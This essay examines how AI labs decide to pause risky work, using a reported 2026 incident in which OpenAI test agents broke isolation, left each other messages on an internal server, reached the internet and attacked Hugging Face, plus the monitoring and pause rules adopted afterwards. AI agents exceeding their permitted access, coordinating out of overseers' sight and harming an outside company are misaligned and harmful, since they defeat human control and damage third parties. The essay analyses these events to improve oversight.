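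That argument has some force, but the change weakens the default rule inside the company. An employee who wants to use the policy to pause a project now has to show both that the danger is serious and that Anthropic is well ahead. Whether Anthropic is ahead has nothing to do with whether the model is safe, and it is hard to establish because rival labs keep their strongest models secret. Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, and it did so that summer.

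### Eight weeks at OpenAI

Before the attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI saw warning signs several times, and the work went on. OpenAI was training and testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In most of this work, the agents were supposed to be cut off from one another, and many were not supposed to reach the internet. They began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and some got online. Most of this timeline comes from a technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August.

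| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They opened a security incident, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' passwords |
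| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident did not recognise the message board or its significance | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked anyone from running it again |

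The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, less than a week after the restart. OpenAI stopped the test for good 23 days after the on-call staff had advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. In between, the test was interrupted only once, when the server failed.

Shutting the models down also took time. By 23 July, teams had reported stopping all work with the family of research models that drove the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A lab that relies on halting everything quickly needs a list of what is running. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders stop every test of a given type at once.

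OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much it blames itself. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". The post also acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

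### Disagreement, silence or unclear ownership?

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. They remain anonymous, but the reporters saw the emails.

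The two employees were in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. They had to make a case strong enough to delay a release, while nobody had to show that the monitoring was adequate. Their complaint turned out to be largely right. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run on the tests involved in the attack. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

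Silence is a weaker explanation. The responders on 27 June found the message board and gave advice about it. It isn't clear from OpenAI's account whether the team that saw the agents' behaviour in late May kept it to themselves or reported it to someone who didn't pass it on. There is also some evidence that staff felt able to speak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until their dismissal staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They have reason to speak well of that culture because they are defending it, but two of them worked on the investigation of the attack. They also say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, so silence may be a greater danger in the next incident than it was in this one.

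Unclear ownership is the explanation that best fits the events of June and July. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of the response did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the takeover of the server as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests resume. Whether it was safe to keep testing models that behaved this way was as much a question for alignment researchers as for security staff, but apparently nobody had the job of asking it. As with Columbia, several people had parts of the evidence, but no one put them together.

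OpenAI's own remedies suggest the same. The company acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and it has promised to specify which teams must respond and who decides. Responsibility seems to have been clearer at the top. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Times investigation, reports employees as saying that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions. That would not have helped if they never learned why the message board mattered.

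This diagnosis depends heavily on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The late-May observation, the on-call advice and the repairs before the restart all fall outside that period.

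### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI changed who was responsible for judging catastrophic risks soon after the attack. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed those risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (TNW) that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams handle separate subjects.

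There are reasonable arguments for dividing the work. Warnings can pile up in a central risk team, while people who work beside the engineers understand the models better and can get problems fixed sooner. But a single team can see connections between subjects, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible for a rating.

The July incident makes the second argument more persuasive. It began as a cybersecurity test and became a problem of models pursuing goals nobody had given them, so in a company organised by subject, each specialist could again see only part of such a problem. If Jain has the authority and time to combine the specialists' findings, the new structure may work well. The structure did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion about Astra on 7 August, about a week after the reported change, though OpenAI had not said who made that decision.

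### From stopping single tests to pausing training

After the attack, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for much of its research. It paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Teams then had to show that each piece of work could resume safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring.

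The largest training run of this kind that OpenAI had planned was still on hold when the pause ended. The company was first using smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. Much of the work on Astra also remained paused until it met the new security requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. This order is sensible because stopping safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the pause.

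*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Two months earlier, staff had needed to show that a test was dangerous enough to stop, whereas this decision required evidence that the model was safe enough to release.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

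OpenAI also made pausing the default in future emergencies. Monitoring software now examines its more capable models' actions and written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

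On 27 June, the on-call staff investigated the alert, found that the activity was real and judged that it didn't justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, if the software had placed the alert in the most serious category, they would have had to pause the test once they found that the activity was real, without needing to predict an attack on another company.

The effect of the rule depends on the alerts that nobody can resolve in time. Suppose that 2 out of every 100 severe alerts are real, and that within half an hour responders clear 80 of the 98 false ones and confirm one of the real ones. That leaves 19 unresolved alerts, one of them real. A team that follows OpenAI's rule will pause for all 19 and catch the real hazard, which a team that continues until someone proves danger would miss, but 18 of the pauses will be unnecessary. The rule is therefore worth having if a missed hazard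 is more than 18 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, a condition that is easy to meet when a pause lasts only a few hours.

A longer deadline would give responders time to clear more false alerts, but would also give a dangerous model longer to act. In July, the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to high-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process should take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July but may not be for a more capable model. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

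For now, the rule still depends on people to carry it out. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says the teams are "expected to pause". Three tired teams at four in the morning, with an important run at stake, may find it easier to declare an alert false than to stop. OpenAI is working on a system that would end tests if nobody answers a page. OpenAI could also check a random sample of dismissed alerts to find out how often responders called an alert "conclusively" false when they only thought it was probably false.

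The rule doesn't cover every way a warning might arrive. The team that noticed the agents in late May raised no automatic alert, and the two employees who emailed executives were worried about the monitoring itself. OpenAI has promised a procedure for handling misbehaviour that staff notice, with set levels of severity and a response for each. It has also promised to clarify decision rights, including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. When it made these promises in August, it had not named who would hold those rights. Warnings about the monitoring itself also need a formal channel, because monitors can't detect that there are too few of them.

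The safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Research teams bear that cost every day but benefit only when something goes wrong, so managers will be tempted to relax the requirement after a year without incidents.

### How Anthropic's pause compared

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Nolan links the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

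The two companies chose different defaults for a model that misbehaves during a test. Anthropic's new software blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI's alerts a person first and allows half an hour for an investigation. Anthropic's approach leaves less time for harm and doesn't require anyone to make an unpopular decision at night. It will also end some innocent tasks, but restarting one task is easy. A short investigation before stopping is easier to justify for a whole training run, where a mistaken halt is much more disruptive.

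Executives decided on both pauses in training after something had already gone wrong. Around the same time, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for a way to slow the field down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of ad hoc ones. In June 2026, an employee at either company who thought training should pause could not have pointed to a rule that required a pause in response to that month's events. With such a rule, the employee would only have had to show that the agreed event had occurred.

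## Closing the dispute and spotting paralysis

A team can follow a default rule while people disagree, but somebody still has to end the disagreement. Until then, the disputed run stays halted or continues despite doubts about it, and the people who would build a missing safeguard don't know whether to start. Each meeting takes time that the team could spend looking for the next hazard. If the disagreement ends too early, though, the team may settle on the wrong answer and stop checking it.

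### Agreeing too fast and never agreeing

In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. The study was large and careful, so most researchers reasonably trusted it and dropped the bacterial theory for the next 20 years. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was the main cause of ulcers.

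In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of how this can happen. Each scientist in a small group chooses between two methods, one with a success rate of 50% and the other 49.9%. In every round they run 1,000 trials of the method they currently think is better. Then they revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

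A scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures. The scientist expects the method to succeed with probability α / (α + β). After s successes in n new trials, this becomes

(α + s) / (α + β + n).

Suppose the better method has an unlucky round and succeeds only 480 times in 1,000. A round at least that bad happens about 11% of the time. A scientist who started with α = β = 2 now expects a success rate of 48.0%, and will switch if they expect 49% from the other method. A more stubborn scientist, who started with α = β = 2,000, expects 49.6% and keeps using it. If everyone switches, nobody tests the abandoned method any more, so the group may never discover its mistake.

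In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours found the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard everything. Misleading results reached fewer people, so someone usually kept using the better method. Very stubborn scientists did best with full communication, because it took a lot of evidence to change their minds. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often hadn't agreed by the end. Zollman concluded that diverse opinions benefit a community only if the diversity is temporary.

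Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran a version of the model with a much wider range of settings. With ten scientists, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points once the better method worked 51% of the time against 50% for the other, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from limited communication even when the methods were almost equal. With 100 scientists, fully connected groups succeeded in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average, while groups where each scientist had two neighbours always succeeded but took 1,977 rounds. Limited communication helped noticeably only with few scientists, little data per round and almost no difference between the methods.

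Zollman's later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), accepts that diversity helps only with difficult problems and that preserving it delays agreement. It also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for a solution sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work.

A safety team is small and short of data, so it may fall within the narrow range where the effect occurs. If two safeguards are almost equally good, choosing the worse one usually does little harm, though a difference of a tenth of a percentage point could matter a great deal if each failure is a catastrophe. Even so, hiding results from colleagues would be a poor remedy, because a hidden result may be the one that reveals a hazard. In Rosenstock's simulations, fully connected groups also did better when they collected more data before changing their minds. A lab could do the same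 and keep one person working on the rejected explanation until an agreed date.

What people tell each other also affects whether a group can settle a dispute. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists choosing between the modern theory that burning takes up oxygen and the older one that it releases a substance called phlogiston. Half the scientists measured gas uptake, and half measured the change in weight, which distinguishes the theories. When they shared only what each theory predicted, those measuring gas kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves moved to oxygen. A team should therefore ask members which explanation they now believe before it closes a dispute, but late in the discussion, since real people pay less attention to evidence once they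 know what their colleagues prefer.

### Disagree and commit

Managers use the phrase "disagree and commit" for closing a dispute without agreement. People argue against a plan until someone decides, then help carry it out properly even if they still think it is wrong. Jeff Bezos recommended the practice in a letter to Amazon's shareholders published in 2017. When his staff wanted to make a television show he had doubts about, he told them he disagreed but would commit. He wrote that getting his commitment was faster than convincing him would have been.

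In dangerous work, people can safely commit to a decision they disagree with only if they know who made it, their objection stays on record, and everyone knows what would reopen the question.

Before an argument starts, the team should name who will settle it. Otherwise the losing side can keep looking for a more sympathetic manager, and the winning side can't be sure the decision will last.

An objector shouldn't have to withdraw the objection for a dispute to close. Thiokol withdrew its objection before the Challenger launch. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and safety chief stayed on record against flying Discovery even after they had accepted the decision to fly.

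The observation that would reopen the question should depend on how close the decision was. Suppose a team stops work when the chance of danger is above 1%, and the decider puts it at 0.5%. A sign only slightly more than twice as likely to appear in a dangerous run as in a safe one would push the chance above 1%, so even weak evidence should reopen the question. If the decider had put the chance at 0.1%, the sign would have to be about ten times as likely in a dangerous run. The record should also name who will look for the sign and when, because its absence is evidence of safety only if someone is looking.

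People who commit to a run should keep the right to stop it. The member who lost the argument has probably thought hardest about how the run could go wrong, and may be the first to notice if it does.

"Disagree and commit" can become a polite way to tell people to be quiet. When Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pressing his doubts about the Bay of Pigs, he was in effect asking him to commit. A manager can also use the phrase before people have finished disagreeing. A junior researcher who loses every argument, and earns praise for accepting the outcome, may conclude that arguing is pointless.

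A defender of "disagree and commit" can reply that people commit to an action, not a belief, so nobody has to pretend to be persuaded. Without a rule for ending arguments, the most senior or most persistent person tends to win, which also silences people. This reply is convincing only where objections are actually written down and conditions for reopening the decision are actually set. In Bezos's example, the boss committed to his subordinates' choice, which suggests also checking who commits in a given lab. If only junior people do, the objection that the practice silences people is probably right about that lab.

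### When one objection cancelled everything

Few institutions have given a dissenter as much power as the Sejm, the parliament of Poland–Lithuania. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could end a session by objecting, a right known as the *liberum veto*. The Sejm treated the laws of a session as a whole, so an objection also cancelled everything the session had already agreed. Of the about 150 Sejms that met between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. In 1688 a session broke up before its proceedings had begun.

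The belief that laws needed everyone's consent did not by itself paralyze the Polish Sejm. Most deputies already held it between 1572 and 1652, yet only 11 of the 69 ordinary Sejms in that period ended without passing laws, according to Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*. Deputies passed some laws over objections and dropped other proposals. A diary of the 1611 session describes members crossing out and tearing up the contested items at the end. The remaining 140 became law.

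The veto also had a serious purpose. Czapliński points out that the king could win over a majority by handing out estates and honorary offices, so majority rule might have let him impose his will on the gentry. Employees of a lab whose executives control pay and promotion might make a similar argument for letting one person stop the work. But the veto made it easier to block the Sejm than to pass a law, because a foreign government needed to bribe only one deputy. By Jędruch's count, Russia sponsored 11 vetoes between 1697 and 1763. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but Poland's neighbours divided up the last of its territory four years later.

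A researcher's right to pause a run is much less dangerous than the veto if the pause affects only that run and a review follows within hours. The older Polish practice of removing the contested item and keeping the rest is a good model. If a lab's staff dispute whether an agent should have internet access, the lab can often leave it off and run the other tests.

Companies can create a similar problem without meaning to. Until the early 1990s, IBM let any department head block a company-wide strategy through a process called "non-concur". The disagreement then went up the hierarchy, often for several months. Louis Gerstner abolished the process when he became chief executive.

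### A pause with no end date

In October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or deadly. The pause followed safety breaches involving anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories, as Steenhuysen (2017) reports in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, said the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy.

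The funding pause lasted 1,159 days. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017, the day the health department published its framework for reviewing proposals to work with pathogens made more likely to cause a pandemic. An independent panel must assess each proposal's safety, ethics, risks and benefits before the department considers it, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017).

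The paralysis was only partial. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH went on assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause. The government may also have been right to take its time over rules for work that could start a pandemic. But the restart depended on officials finishing a policy, and they had no deadline. Neither researchers nor critics could end or extend the pause by presenting evidence about whether the laboratories were safe.

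The new policy did not settle the argument. Some scientists still thought the work might do more harm than good, and experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* said the framework left open how to publish the results responsibly. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending another policy.

OpenAI had the opposite problem in July 2026, when it repaired a server and resumed its cybersecurity tests before the people in charge understood what its agents had been doing. A restart condition should address the reason for the stop and specify who will judge whether the team has met the condition, by what date, and what happens if it hasn't.

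For the suspicious training run, the team might agree to restart from the last saved copy if the model completes 500 test tasks without trying to reach a blocked address. A clean result would rule out a rate of attempts above about 0.6% per task, by the usual 95% standard. If the model tries even once, the run stays halted and the team investigates. In either case, the head of safety announces a decision by Friday. Colleagues who think 500 tasks are too few can say so before they know the result.

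### What to measure

A manager can't tell from the mood of a meeting whether a team is arguing productively or is stuck. A few simple records help, though each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first flag (someone raising a concern) to a decision | Nobody knows who decides, or the decider is waiting for everyone to agree | An average can hide a few very long disputes |
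| Stops per quarter | Staff are stopping more or less often than before | The number also depends on how many runs there are and how dangerous they are |
| Share of stops that proved unnecessary | A share near zero suggests the team stops only when it is certain | A stop that prevented an accident may look unnecessary afterwards |
| Disputes reopened without new evidence | People don't accept decisions | Someone may have found a real mistake in how the team read the old evidence |
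| Flags per person at each rank | Junior staff are keeping quiet | Some jobs give people more to notice |
| Time to complete a rehearsed halt | The team can't stop quickly, whatever its rules say | People prepare if they know the date |

The clock should start when anyone first mentions the problem, even in a chat message. If it starts only when someone files a form, a team can look fast by discouraging people from filing.

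A team that stops work at a 1% chance of danger should expect most of its stops to be unnecessary, so a high share of unnecessary stops isn't a failure in itself. Setting a target for any of these figures would make that figure less informative, because people can, for example, meet a target for quick decisions by deciding carelessly.

Surveys can reveal fears that do not appear in these records. In late 2015, a contractor hired by the Office of the Inspector General at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, surveyed the agency's staff about safety culture, and 70% responded. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that 77% that year thought it was safe to speak up, but only 68% said they could "raise any concern without fear of retaliation", and 20% had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction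 in the past year after expressing a differing view on the agency's work.

The wording matters because, judging by these results, some people apparently think it is safe to speak up in general but not about everything. Those who don't answer matter too. If 70% of staff respond and 68% of them feel free to raise any concern, the true figure for the whole staff could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In a team of 40, a fall from 77% to 68% would mean three or four people had changed their minds, so a manager should ask what happened before announcing a trend.

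Zero stops is the hardest figure to interpret. The team may have had no hazards, its monitors may have missed them, or its members may not dare to stop anything. A short period without stops can also be luck. A healthy team that averages two stops a quarter will have none in about 14% of quarters. It would go a whole year without one only about once in 3,000 years, so a year of zeros suggests that something has changed.

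Usually nobody knows how often a healthy team would stop a run. A lab can learn more by secretly planting a harmless copy of a known warning sign in a test and seeing whether anyone stops the test. If nobody does, the team's record of zero stops is no longer reassuring. An announced drill instead tests whether the team can halt a run quickly once someone has decided to.

### An invented audit of a 40-person team

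The team in this example and all its figures are invented. The team has 8 senior staff, 20 mid-level researchers and 12 junior ones, and an auditor has collected a year of records.

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Flags | 36 (10, 11, 9 and 6 by quarter) |
| Time to a decision | 33 took 3 days on average; the other three took 71, 83 and 94 days |
| Stops | 6 (2, 3, 1 and 0 by quarter), of which 4 proved unnecessary |
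| Disputes reopened | 9, of which 7 had no new evidence |
| Flags by rank | Senior: 19 (2.4 each); mid-level: 14 (0.7 each); junior: 3 (0.25 each) |
| Rehearsed halts (target: 60 minutes) | 22, 35 and 48 minutes by day; 5 hours at night |
| Staff who say it is safe to speak up | 24 of the 26 senior and mid-level staff who answered; 4 of the 8 junior staff who answered |

The team settles most disputes within days, but three long ones raise its average time to a decision to just under ten days. All three were about whether a model could have internet access, as were five of the seven disputes that people reopened without new evidence. The training and security groups each thought the decision was theirs, and more discussion of the risks won't settle who decides. The lab's director should give the decision to one named person and require new evidence, or a specific error in the old analysis,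 before anyone reopens it.

The six stops give no reason for alarm. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the two justified stops prevented as much harm as 198 false stops would cause, and only four of the stops were false. The lack of stops in the last quarter could easily be chance, since the earlier quarters averaged two. The auditor should still read the six flags from that quarter to see whether any warranted a stop.

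The results for junior staff are more worrying. Overall, 82% of survey respondents think it is safe to speak up, which is better than the NRC's 77%, but only half of the junior respondents agree, and four junior staff didn't answer. If everyone were equally likely to raise a flag, junior staff would have raised about 11 of the 36, and the chance of their raising three or fewer would be about 1 in 540. That figure overstates the evidence, because a few talkative senior people may account for many of the flags. But the junior staff in this team watch the overnight runs, so they should have at least as much to report as anyone else.

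They are also the people on duty when the team is slowest to stop. The night-time drill took five hours because the only person with the password to shut down the computers was asleep. The lab can fix this in a day by giving the night shift the password and the authority to use it. It should then repeat the drill without warning, with a junior researcher in charge.

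## When the dispute is whether the work should go on at all

A clean result on 500 test tasks might persuade a doubtful colleague that a training run can restart, but not that anyone should build the model at all. That broader objection is about where the project leads, whether a rival would build the same thing anyway, and whether a few thousand people have the right to take risks on behalf of everyone else. A single run provides little evidence on any of these questions, and no manager can promise to answer them quickly. The disagreement usually continues after the immediate decision is made, and each team member has to choose how to respond.

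### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so they spend longer trying voice. It also makes a threat to leave more persuasive, because managers notice when a committed member is close to quitting.

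Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman saw that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, and they were the ones who would have complained loudest. The railways had public funding, so they could manage without that business.

Hirschman also noticed that people can't escape some harms by leaving. A researcher who quits a lab for fear of a catastrophe would still be a victim of it if it happened. That is a serious reason to stay and act as a restraint, but Hirschman warned that it can also excuse staying forever, because the worse an organisation gets, the more it seems to need a sensible person inside.

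### When the doubters leave

Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers think the lab may have to abandon its main project. Each year 20% of these doubters leave, compared with 5% of the other researchers, and only one in ten of the replacements shares their doubts. After five years, the lab has 12 or 13 doubters, and the chance that a random review panel of five includes at least one has fallen from 84% to about 50%.

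A survey of this lab would show growing agreement, and its managers might conclude that they had won the argument, although nobody had changed their mind. The remaining staff may also find it harder to halt a run, since fewer of them would be relieved to see it stop. This effect isn't certain, because doubters are not always better at spotting hazards, and one who objects to everything can teach colleagues to ignore objections. But a lab that relies on doubters to halt runs needs to know how many still work there.

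### Three objections to the atomic bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so most of them never heard his argument. His departure had no visible effect on the project. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

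In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They predicted it would start an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. The same month, a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the plan did not change.

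Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Franck Report, then organised a petition to President Truman. Its 70 signatories asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Oppenheimer wouldn't let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until August. Truman probably never saw it.

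None of these objections changed how the United States used the bomb. The Chicago scientists had more success after the war, when they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. By then they could speak in public, and the people they were criticising no longer controlled the decision.

Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though the original reason for the project was gone. Nobody had arranged to reconsider then whether the bomb was worth building. A modern lab could write down why it is taking its risks and set dates for checking whether the reason still holds. For example, if the reason is that a less careful rival is about to develop the technology first, somebody should regularly check how close the rival is.

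### How a split at OpenAI produced a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and advised people to leave with colleagues they trust and pursue their own vision.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he hoped a company that built AI carefully and still succeeded would put pressure on others to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. In Hirschman's terms, this is exit arranged so that the organisation left behind has to notice it.

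There is some evidence that leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic worked. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced comparable documents. But OpenAI lost people who might have argued for caution from inside, and it gained a strong competitor. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He thinks the company's record vindicates the choice, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if the group had stayed.

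### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had unusually strong authority to stop work. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. By the following Wednesday, Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

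This may not have been a dispute about whether to continue the work. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

It is the best test so far of whether a formal power can survive the opposition of nearly everyone it affects. The employees, who wanted the company to carry on as before, defeated the board by threatening to leave. The directors had given them very little explanation, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale. A board that may need to halt a project should therefore work out beforehand what evidence it could show the staff and what would happen to their jobs and shares.

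### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups.

Leike wrote in a public post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post drew 6.1 million views. Leike also said his team had struggled to get computing power. Within two weeks, OpenAI's board created a safety committee. Altman was one of its members, and the company did not present it as a response to Leike.

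Leike then joined Anthropic, an example of sorting between companies. When a researcher who thinks one lab is careless moves to one that seems more careful, the second lab becomes more cautious and the first less so. The researcher may do more good at the new lab, but the old lab's models can still cause a catastrophe.

### A letter that people could sign for different reasons

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open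 Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 names and reproduces an early tally by company:

| Company | Share of employees who had signed by 28 July | Signatures | Employees listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The shares of staff who signed the letter are a poor guide to opinion. The totals include staff who do no research, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may never have seen the letter.

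You can't tell from the signatures how many people want to stop, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for any company to slow down now. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks survival requires a coordinated slowdown. A colleague who posts as @viemccoy also signed but opposes a stop. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

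Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised this vagueness. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity, and readers may assume the milder meaning. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks clearer wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

Signing carried little professional risk, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that both companies endorsed the letter and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can oppose their employers, but better evidence that people who disagree about stopping can agree on what to prepare. A divided team could begin by working out what its own members agree to prepare.

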